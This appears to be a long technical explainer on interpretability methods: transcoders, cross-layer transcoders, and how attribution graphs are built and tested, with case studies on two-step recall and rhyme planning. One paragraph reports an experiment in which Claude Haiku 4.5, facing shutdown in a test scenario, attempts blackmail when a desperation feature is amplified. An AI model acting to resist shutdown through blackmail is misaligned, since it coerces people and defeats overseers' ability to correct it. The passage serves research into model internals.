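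This comparison is biased in favour of features. Error nodes can hold a lot of information that nobody has interpreted, and removing the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the model's activity, including coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used MLP neurons and needed far fewer of them for the same kind of behaviour.

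The graphs suggest how the models find the right verb in sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote verbs that match. Others detect where the clause about the teacher ends and help carry the subject's number to that point. But to keep the graphs small enough to label by hand, the researchers cut them to 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and each graph preserved only 21% of its model's performance.

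The method made it practical to search for causes among a huge number of features, but MLP layers remained difficult because the derivative still depends on which neurons are active on a given prompt. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general result but loses information about what mattered on any one of them.

### Transcoders and the greater-than circuit

A transcoder avoids tracing through the neurons by replacing them. It computes its feature values $f_i$ as a sparse autoencoder does, but from the input $x$ of an MLP layer, and it adds up the features' directions $d_i$ to predict the layer's output:

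$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training penalises prediction errors and feature activity, as before. The result is a wider layer that does approximately the same job with only a few units active at a time. If feature $i$ is in an earlier layer and feature $j$ in a later one, the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ at the same token is

$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

Here $w_j$ holds the encoder's weights for feature $j$. The first factor depends on the prompt. The second is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection on every prompt. Suppose an Austin feature in a later transcoder has the input $T + 2C - 3$. Texas with an activity of 2 always contributes 2 to this sum, whether or not "capital" is active. A threshold still applies, but only once, to the total, and the researcher can see every term in that total. A path through an attention head works similarly,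 except that the product also includes the head's attention weight on that prompt.

Dunefsky and colleagues checked whether this convenience made the features harder to understand. Without knowing which type each feature was, they examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as autoencoders at preserving the model's predictions with a given number of active features. However, they tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have given transcoders an advantage.

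A more demanding test was to work out what a feature represents from its connections alone. The researchers picked a random feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and studied its inputs without reading any text that activated it. The strongest inputs came from features for a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening bracket further back. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between bracketed academic citations. They then read the texts and found semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

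Dunefsky and colleagues then turned to a behaviour that others had already studied neuron by neuron. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Earlier work had shown that the MLP in layer 10 matters for this. Dunefsky's team ran all 100 versions of the prompt, from 1700 to 1799, and examined the layer-10 features whose activity varied most. An attention head in layer 9 passes information about the starting year to these features. Each of the top three responds to years in a certain range and promotes the years that follow, so a few overlapping ranges could produce roughly a greater-than rule.

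The researchers also kept only the most variable features or neurons in the layer, switched off the rest, and measured how strongly the model still preferred later years. Features did better than neurons when fewer than 24 were kept. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because it promotes all years about equally. With that feature removed, a few features recovered most of the original performance, and matching them took many more neurons. Even the full transcoder, however, did worse than the original layer. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the layer-9 head looks at the starting year.

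Much of the 2025 method was therefore already available outside Anthropic. Two groups, one at Anthropic, had suggested transcoders earlier without exploring them in detail, and Dunefsky and colleagues say a conversation with Anthropic's Joshua Batson inspired their work. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs follow essentially the same logic as those of Dunefsky and colleagues, and they also name Ge and colleagues as close predecessors. They trace the idea back to Anthropic's 2021 paper on attention-only models. That paper discussed how to extend its analysis to MLP layers, and transcoders later supplied units for doing so.

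### One feature across many layers

When each layer has its own dictionary, a feature that persists in the residual stream is listed again for every layer where it is present. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features last through five layers and together produce a third, which is present in the last three. This mechanism has three features and two connections, but separate autoencoders would list 13 features, and most of the connections between them would show only a feature carrying over to the next layer.

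A crosscoder is meant to recover that simpler description. It takes in the activity of several layers at once, computes a single set of features, and uses them to reconstruct all the layers. Each feature has its own direction in every layer. This addresses both duplication and cross-layer superposition, because one feature can represent the contributions of several layers.

The team compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate autoencoders. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, but in large training runs it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. It could also describe the whole model's activity with far fewer active features. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded in the surrounding ones, often gradually, while their directions drifted. Several layers may build a feature together, or one layer may produce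 it and later ones amplify it, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

Causes are hard to trace with a crosscoder that reads every layer, because a feature's value can depend on layers later than those it helps reconstruct. The team therefore tried versions in which each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. One of these, the cross-layer transcoder, predicts MLP outputs and became the basis of the 2025 attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues warned that a graph whose features can write directly to much later layers probably differs from the causal steps in the model.

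### Telling similar features apart by their connections

Later work at Anthropic tested whether a feature's connections reveal something its usual description misses. In the May 2026 update, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that are active on the word "green" when a model is asked for the colour of grass. The two respond to similar texts and promote similar words, but suppressing one changes the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other has no effect.

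The two features differ in the later features they connect to. The first leads to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", and the second to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed the second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

For a broader test, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when they suppressed it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, using different information each time. A score of 0 means Claude always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

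| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and its main downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the change from the first score to the last would move the right feature from an average position of about 2.8 to 2.4. The researchers call the improvement modest, and ten groups is a small sample. They had also chosen features with similar ordinary descriptions, so it is unsurprising that those descriptions did little better than chance.

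They also tried the approach on a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Strengthening that feature led the model to attempt blackmail, but strengthening any of the others did not.

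## How an attribution graph is built

The tracing method that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025 begins with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the crosscoder variant that predicts MLP outputs. They train one CLT per model. For each prompt, they build a version of the model that computes with the CLT's features, calculate how much every active feature contributes to every later one, and keep only the most influential parts. A researcher labels and groups these parts. The graph describes the version built for the prompt rather than the original model, so the researcher tests it with interventions.

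### The cross-layer transcoder

A CLT has one layer of features for every MLP layer in the model. Feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ reads the residual stream as the MLP in that layer receives it:

$$f_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(w_i^{\ell} \cdot x^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at that point and $w_i^\ell$ holds the feature's encoder weights. JumpReLU keeps a number if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.6 stays 0.6, whereas an ordinary ReLU would keep both.

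An ordinary transcoder feature writes only to the output of its own layer. A CLT feature has a separate direction for its own layer and for each later one, and the CLT predicts the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ by adding up what all features in that layer and the earlier ones write to it:

$$\hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \sum_i f_i^{k}\, d_i^{\,k \to \ell}$$

If the MLPs in layers 3, 4 and 5 all strengthen the same Texas direction, a single CLT feature in layer 3 can account for all three contributions.

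Training adjusts the encoder weights and directions to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat m^{\ell} - m^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\|D_i^{\ell}\|\, f_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first part is the prediction error, added up over all layers. In the second part, $D_i^\ell$ is one long vector made by joining all the directions of a feature, $\|D_i^\ell\|$ is its length, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty works almost like a count of the active features. In the earlier autoencoder example, lowering feature C from 5 to 4.5 reduced the penalty by 0.5, which made it worthwhile to understate the feature. With the tanh penalty (and $c$ and $\|D_i^\ell\|$ both equal to 1),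 the same change reduces the penalty by less than 0.0002.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes for two models. The CLTs for a small 18-layer research model had from 300,000 to 10 million features, and those for Claude 3.5 Haiku had from 300,000 to 30 million. The largest CLT for the small model has 88 active features on an average token, and the largest one for Haiku has 235. Training these two CLTs took about 3 billion and 16 billion tokens of text, respectively.

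The paper gives outside researchers estimates of the computing time needed to train a CLT for Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. On one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, a CLT with 2 million features would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter model. One with 5 million features would take about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model. A team needs to train each CLT only once, because it can be used for every prompt.

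### A stand-in that agrees with the model on one prompt

Replacing each MLP's output with the CLT's prediction, while keeping the attention layers, produces a replacement model. The predictions are slightly wrong, and the errors build up because each layer's input is already altered by the errors of earlier layers. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts.

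To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt. They first run the original model and record each MLP's output at each position. The difference between that output and the CLT's prediction is the error term, which the local replacement model adds to the prediction as a constant. For example, if an MLP's output is (2.0, 1.0) and the CLT predicts (1.8, 1.1), the error term is (0.2, −0.1).

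The researchers also freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run. This makes a feature's effect through an attention head proportional to the feature's activation, as in Anthropic's earlier work on attention-only models.

The first section left a rescaling step out of the residual stream formula, and that step would break this proportionality. Before a layer reads the stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, so a feature that makes the stream larger weakens everything else in it. Ameisen and colleagues freeze these denominators too.

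After these changes, every internal value and output score matches the original model on the chosen prompt. The match would be perfect even if no CLT feature were active, because the error terms make up for whatever the CLT gets wrong, but the graph would then explain almost nothing. The match holds only for the unaltered prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

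The features' thresholds are the only remaining nonlinear steps. Between one feature's activity and another's input, the model only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. The drawback, as in the work of Dunefsky and colleagues, is that the graph doesn't explain the attention weights.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. A feature active at three positions appears as three nodes. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source implementation that includes just enough output tokens to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to a maximum of ten.

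An edge measures how much a source node $s$ directly adds to a target node $t$. When the source is a feature, the edge is its activity times a virtual weight:

$$e_{s \to t} = f_s\, v_{s \to t}$$

The virtual weight combines everything the source writes to the stream before the target reads it. If both features are at the same position and no attention head is involved, it is the dot product

$$v_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} d_s^{\,\ell_s \to \ell}\Big) \cdot w_t$$

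where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features. (The frozen denominators rescale it, which the formula leaves out.) Suppose a Texas feature writes to the last three layers of a model, and its directions there have dot products of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 with the weights that compute the score for "Austin". The virtual weight is then 0.8.

Each route through attention heads adds a term that includes their frozen attention weights, so part of the virtual weight depends on the prompt.

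Token and error nodes have no activity to multiply by, so their edges are the dot product of the token's embedding, or of the error term, with what the target reads. Error nodes receive no edges, because the CLT does not explain where the error came from. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that, for an output token, the graph takes the weights that compute its score and subtracts the average of such weights over the whole vocabulary. This removes effects that raise every token's score by the same amount, which would not change any probability.

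Because every direct effect is linear, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation $h_t$, the number it has before JumpReLU applies the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s e_{s \to t}$$

An invented and greatly reduced graph for the Dallas prompt shows how this works. It has one token, one error node, one feature and one output:

| Source | Target | Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
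| "Dallas" (token) | Texas (feature) | 1.2 | 80% |
| Error node | Texas (feature) | 0.3 | 20% |
| Texas (feature) | "Austin" (output) | 1.2 | 80% |
| "Dallas" (token) | "Austin" (output) | 0.3 | 20% |

The Texas feature has a pre-activation of 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. If its threshold is below 1.5, its activity is also 1.5, and with a virtual weight of 0.8 it adds 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 to the score for "Austin". The other 0.3 of the score comes from "Dallas" without passing through the Texas feature. The graph can therefore show both the two-step computation and the shortcut, with the size of each.

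Software finds the edges by working backwards from one target at a time. It carries the target's input weights back through the frozen attention heads to every earlier layer and position, and compares them with each source's output there. One backward pass gives all the edges into that target, so the total computation grows with the number of active features. Unlike the estimates of Marks and colleagues, these direct effects are exact as long as attention and normalisation stay frozen.

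### Indirect influence

A direct edge can understate how much a node matters. In the invented graph, the edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" supplies only a fifth of the input to "Austin", although nearly everything in the graph depends on "Dallas". The error node has no edge to "Austin", but it affects the answer through the Texas node.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate influence along every path. They drop the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The results go into a matrix $A$ with one row for each target and one column for each source. With the nodes in the order "Dallas", error, Texas, "Austin", the example gives

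$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix $B$ adds them all up:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum always ends, because edges lead only from earlier layers to later ones, and in the example it ends after two terms. The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 0.2 for the direct path plus 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the path through Texas, or 0.84 in total. The influence of the error node is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The two add up to 1 because every path in the graph starts at a token or an error node. If a graph has several output tokens, the researchers average a node's influence on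 them, weighting each token by its probability.

Because influence is calculated without signs, a path that raises the score for "Austin" by 2 and another that lowers it by 2 both count as strong influences, even though they cancel in the model. Influence therefore measures how involved a node is in the computation, and a researcher has to look at the signed edges to see whether the node helped or hindered the answer.

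### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues discard most of it. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. Then they rank the remaining edges, weighting each by its target's influence on the output, and keep the top ones that account for about 98%. In the invented graph, "Dallas" has an influence of 0.84, Texas 0.8 and the error node 0.16. "Dallas" and Texas already account for 91% of the total, so a threshold of 80% removes the error node.

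With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and picked them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

### Two scores for gaps in a graph

Error nodes show where the CLT failed, and the team uses two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on them.

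The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt tokens and passes only through features. In the invented graph it is 0.84. A path that passes through any error node doesn't count towards the score, even if features explain every other step.

The completeness score instead measures the share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. In the example, tokens and features supply all of the input to "Austin", which has a weight of 1, and 80% of the input to Texas, which has a weight of 0.8. The score is (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8) / 1.8, or about 0.91. It is higher than the replacement score because it counts the input to "Austin" as fully explained, even though part of the input to Texas is not.

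The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows with path length. If every node in a chain, including the output, gets a fifth of its input from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.8 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a chain of two such nodes and 0.41 for four.

Ameisen and colleagues also use these scores to judge how much pruning costs, by counting the removed nodes as errors. They built a graph for an invented organisation's acronym and pruned it to different degrees:

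| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 95% to the default removes about three quarters of the nodes and lowers the completeness score by 0.17. The smaller graph gives a reader much less to understand, but 30% of the weighted input to its nodes comes from outside the graph.

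### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Every step after training would also work with a separate transcoder for each layer. To see whether the more complicated CLT is worth it, the team built graphs of both kinds for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each case. The paper has these figures for two example prompts, an analogy about capital cities and the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone":

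| Prompt and measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals: average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| "Telephone": completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| "Telephone": replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The average path length is the average number of steps from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighted by the strength of each path. In the invented Dallas graph, a one-step path has a strength of 0.2 and a two-step path has a strength of 0.64, so the average is (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.64) / 0.84, or about 1.8.

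On the "telephone" prompt, per-layer transcoders and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) explain nearly the same share of the input to each node. The CLT has a much higher replacement score, plausibly because its paths are shorter and each extra step is another chance to run into an error. The ranking also held on average over a test set of 260 prompts. Moving from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change, while adding more features brought smaller and smaller improvements.

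A CLT shortens paths mostly by merging repeated steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the graph from per-layer transcoders has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT merges them all into features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the steps repeat because the residual stream in many models grows from layer to layer. Each layer reads a rescaled stream, so old information fades unless later layers keep strengthening it. Per-layer transcoders list each of these boosts as a new feature, and if they miss one, the chain breaks and can't be traced further back.

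The merging can also hide steps that the model takes. In the per-layer graph for the same prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then city and country features strengthen each other in turn. The CLT's graph shows none of this. If the original model works that way, the CLT gets the right result through different steps, which is the danger that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

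A CLT also has many more parameters than a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Both have the same number of encoder weights, but in an 18-layer model the CLT has about nine times as many decoder weights. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, the CLT still did better on some measures and about as well on others. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, later compared the two on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders to study the Qwen-3 models, so the choice affects how tidy a graph is more than whether researchers can build one.

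A researcher can get a small graph by training a transcoder to activate very few features or by pruning a larger graph afterwards. In the same comparison on GPT-2, combining the two worked better than relying on either alone. The group recommends training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

### Labels and supernodes

The procedure is automatic up to this point and produces a list of numbered features with edges between them. A researcher then has to work out what each feature stands for. As with earlier dictionaries, the researcher looks at the texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes, but can now also use its neighbours in the graph.

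Ameisen and colleagues found two groups of features easy to label. Many features in early layers respond to a particular word. Many in late layers promote a particular word, and the team labels these "say X" features. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. The team sometimes started from labels that a language model had written, but generally found human labels more reliable.

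One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym. Three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to different spellings of the word or to different contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that "digital" starts with a D, and all three features promote the same later features. The researchers therefore group them into one node, called a supernode.

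In the resulting diagram, the supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right place. These promote features for saying "DAG", which raise the score of the output. The word supernodes also have direct edges to the output, through attention heads alone. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym that starts with N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads get their information, which the graph does not show because the attention weights are frozen.

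The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average. For each feature in the target group, the researchers add up the share of its input that comes from the source group. They then average these sums over the target group, giving more weight to features that get most of their input from outside the group.

Supernodes are necessary partly because CLT features are often narrower than the concepts researchers care about. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model produces the word, and features in larger CLTs tended to be even narrower. Without supernodes, a graph would split one role among many nodes, each of which would look unimportant.

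Researchers use judgment to group features into supernodes. They may group features that respond to similar texts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on what they want to show. They sometimes include a feature that also responds to something unrelated. For example, one feature in a Michael Jordan supernode activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. The team tried to automate the grouping with clustering methods, but no method produced all the groupings it needed. Two researchers could therefore draw different supernode diagrams of the same graph.

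### Constrained patching

To test a graph, researchers change the activity of a supernode in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. This is awkward with CLT features because they write to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the activity in layer 2 may have caused some of the activity in layer 3. If a researcher adds the feature's direction in layer 2 and lets the model run, layer 3 already responds, so adding the feature's direction in layer 3 as well would count part of the effect twice.

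The team avoids this with what it calls constrained patching. The researchers choose a range of layers and take the MLP outputs in those layers from an unaltered run. They add to each output the change in the feature's contribution to that layer. If the Texas feature has an activity of 1.5 and they multiply it by −1, the activity falls by 3, so they subtract 3 times the feature's direction for each layer. They then hold these outputs fixed and let the model compute all later layers. Attention weights stay at their original values throughout.

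Because the outputs within the range are fixed, no indirect effects can develop there, and some predictions are almost certain to come true. Suppose a Dallas feature in layer 1 activates a Texas feature that reads the stream in layer 6, and the Texas feature promotes "Austin". If the researchers suppress the Dallas feature in layers 1 to 5, the fall in the Texas feature follows almost directly from the arithmetic of the graph. The real test comes after layer 5, when the model's own MLPs respond to the change. If "Austin" becomes less likely, this supports the link from the Texas feature to "Austin". For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also choose their labels and supernodes before they measure the effects, so they can't adjust the groups to fit the results.

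On the acronym prompt, the researchers multiplied each supernode's activity by −1. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA", as the graph predicts. Suppressing the feature for an A in second place had little effect on the output, although that feature is on one of the graph's main paths. Its supernode has only one feature, while the one for the letter D has six. Multiplying its activity by −5 did change the output.

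The 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65% as the next word after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph for this prompt has two parallel paths. One goes from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other goes from Michael Jordan to basketball. Suppressing either the Michael Jordan features or the sport features had a large effect on the output but a much smaller effect on the other group of features, which is consistent with two separate paths.

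These experiments are easier to pass than they may seem. The researchers usually choose the range of layers that has the largest effect on the output. They also often have to push features well below zero to change the answer, although switching them off would be the more natural test. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps working unless they overcompensate. An alternative called iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range after each change, so it includes indirect effects. But each recomputation introduces new errors, and the test is less precise.

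### The work by hand

Computing a graph is fast once the transcoders exist. With at most 7,500 features per graph, Hanna and Ameisen needed a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model they traced (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two for the largest (14 billion).

Understanding an attribution graph takes much longer than computing it. Anthropic estimated that a circuit takes a few hours of human effort to understand, even when the prompt has only tens of words. The team built an interactive viewer for this work. A researcher clicks on a node to see its strongest inputs and outputs and the texts that activate it, labels it, and pins it to a smaller diagram if it seems important. The researcher then groups the pinned nodes into supernodes and decides which of them to alter in the original model, in which layers and how strongly. Longer prompts have more positions to inspect, each with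 its own active features.

In May 2025, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the release of Anthropic's software for building attribution graphs on open models, along with a free viewer on the website Neuronpedia. Visitors had generated more than 7,000 graphs there when the comparison on GPT-2 was made. The release removed most of the programming, but Hanna and colleagues, who wrote the software, still describe the interpretive work of labelling features and creating supernodes as highly manual. They also point out that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs for many prompts into one account of how a model does a task. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the work of grouping and naming supernodes.

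## Multi-step reasoning and planning a rhyme

The Dallas graph in the last section was invented, with a single Texas feature between "Dallas" and "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues computed the real graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it contains both the two-step computation and the shortcut.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the real graph, features for "Dallas" activate a group of Texas features, with some help from features for "state". In parallel, features for "capital" activate a group that promotes capital city names in general, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups together raise the score for "Austin", partly through direct edges and partly by activating a group of "say Austin" features. The shortcut is another edge, which runs from Dallas to "say Austin" without passing through Texas.

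The group labels simplify what the individual features represent. Each feature in the Texas group responds to a narrower Texas-related context, and the researchers grouped them because together they seem to represent "Texas" on this prompt. One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on mentions of landmarks in central Texas, but it was placed there because it promotes the word "Austin".

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed five of the feature groups in the original model, one at a time, by setting each to −2 times its normal activity. The unaltered model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. Suppressing the Texas, Dallas, "capital" or "say a capital" features cut that probability to 6% or less. Suppressing the "state" features left it at 91%, which fits their minor role in the graph.

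The wrong answers also make sense given which features were suppressed. With the Dallas features suppressed, the most likely answers were Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are state capitals but not the right one. With "say a capital" suppressed, the likely continuations were no longer capitals. Suppressing Dallas weakened the Texas features and left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

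These tests don't show how much the shortcut contributes. Setting the Texas features to −2 times their activity pushes the model away from Texas, possibly strongly enough to cancel the shortcut's effect too.

### Swapping Texas for another place

The researchers then tried to change the intermediate step instead of destroying it. They built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which has California features where the first has Texas features. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with features from four other prompts:

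| Features put in place of Texas | City in the prompt they came from | Injection strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

Swapping Texas for California gives much better evidence than the graph, which describes only the replacement model. Suppression does test the original model, but the model can lose the right answer for many reasons, including general damage from the intervention. A swap has to produce one particular new answer while the prompt still contains the word "Dallas". If the model had only the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", the swap should have had little effect on its answer.

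Sacramento is the best-known of these results but probably the least convincing, because it already had a 33% probability when the researchers only suppressed Dallas. Constantinople is more convincing, because a model that simply no longer represented Texas would be unlikely to give that answer by default.

The injection had to be four times as strong for the three places outside the United States. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt, which asks about a "state". That seems plausible, but it makes those three results weaker evidence about how the model normally works. They show that the later layers can turn a representation of China into "Beijing" if the injection is strong enough.

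The swaps show that the model's later layers use a representation of the state to choose the capital. The shortcut may still matter on the unaltered prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it coexists with the multi-step reasoning. Anthropic's summary for general readers omits this qualification and describes the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", although the graph contains some of both.

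### Two-step recall in other models

According to Hanna and Ameisen, the far smaller Gemma-2 2B has a circuit for questions like the Dallas one that looks similar to Claude's.

Researchers often call the intermediate item, here Texas, the bridge entity. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) studied questions that chain together $k$ facts. The paper used a probe for each step, which is a simple classifier trained to read the bridge entity from the model's internal activity. It also changed the bridge entity at one step while keeping the others fixed, to measure the effect on the answer. It found that models look up the bridge entities layer by layer, and it derived a lower bound on the number of layers needed, which grows with $k$. This makes sense because if the model identifies Texas only in its last few layers, it has no layers left to look up the capital.

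Tracing the intermediate step may also help explain why models so often fail at two-step questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that a model can answer both single-fact questions correctly and still get the combined question wrong. Earlier analyses found that even when the model retrieves the right bridge entity (the intermediate answer that links the two facts), its higher layers often don't use it. A Texas feature can therefore be active without affecting the answer, and swapping it for another state's feature tests whether it does.

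*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes, based on interventions across layers and token positions, that recall is probabilistic and depends on the accumulated context as well as the previous step, rather than following an orderly chain. Recalling an earlier fact makes recalling a later one more likely, and vice versa. On this account, "Dallas" and "capital" together could begin to activate "Austin" before the model has finished recalling "Texas", much like the shortcut edge in Claude's graph. The graph would then be accurate about what influences what, but misleading about the order.

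### The couplet ending in "rabbit"

The Dallas question concerns the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to produce the next word. The other case study examines whether the model also prepares for a word several tokens ahead.

A model could improvise rhyming verse, writing each line without regard to the rhyme until the last word, then looking for one that rhymes and fits the sentence. It could also plan, choosing candidate last words before it starts the line and then writing towards one of them. Improvisation is the natural guess for a system trained to predict one word at a time, and Anthropic reports that the team set out to show that the model did not plan.

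The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet starting with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph for "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found an important group of features on the newline token, before the second line begins. If the model had improvised, the graph should have shown features for the sound and the subject coming together at the end of the second line. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhyming with that sound, and these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". The features for both words then feed into the "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. The features for the candidate words seem to be the same ones that are active when the model reads those words in ordinary text.

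To find out where these candidates matter, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature found in another poem. They did this at one token at a time and measured the probability that the last word would be "green". It rose only when they intervened at the newline. This is surprising, because one would expect a change right before the last word to influence it most directly.

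The candidate rhymes also affect the words leading up to them. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features on the newline promote features for comparisons, as in "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" after the model had written "His hunger was", the line continued with "a powerful habit".

In a further experiment, the researchers intervened at the newline and let the model write the entire second line, 500 times for each condition:

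| Change at the newline | Most common last words |
|---|---|
| None | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | it 30%, all others about 1% or less |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress rhymes with "it", inject rhymes with "ee" | glee 14%, see 5% |

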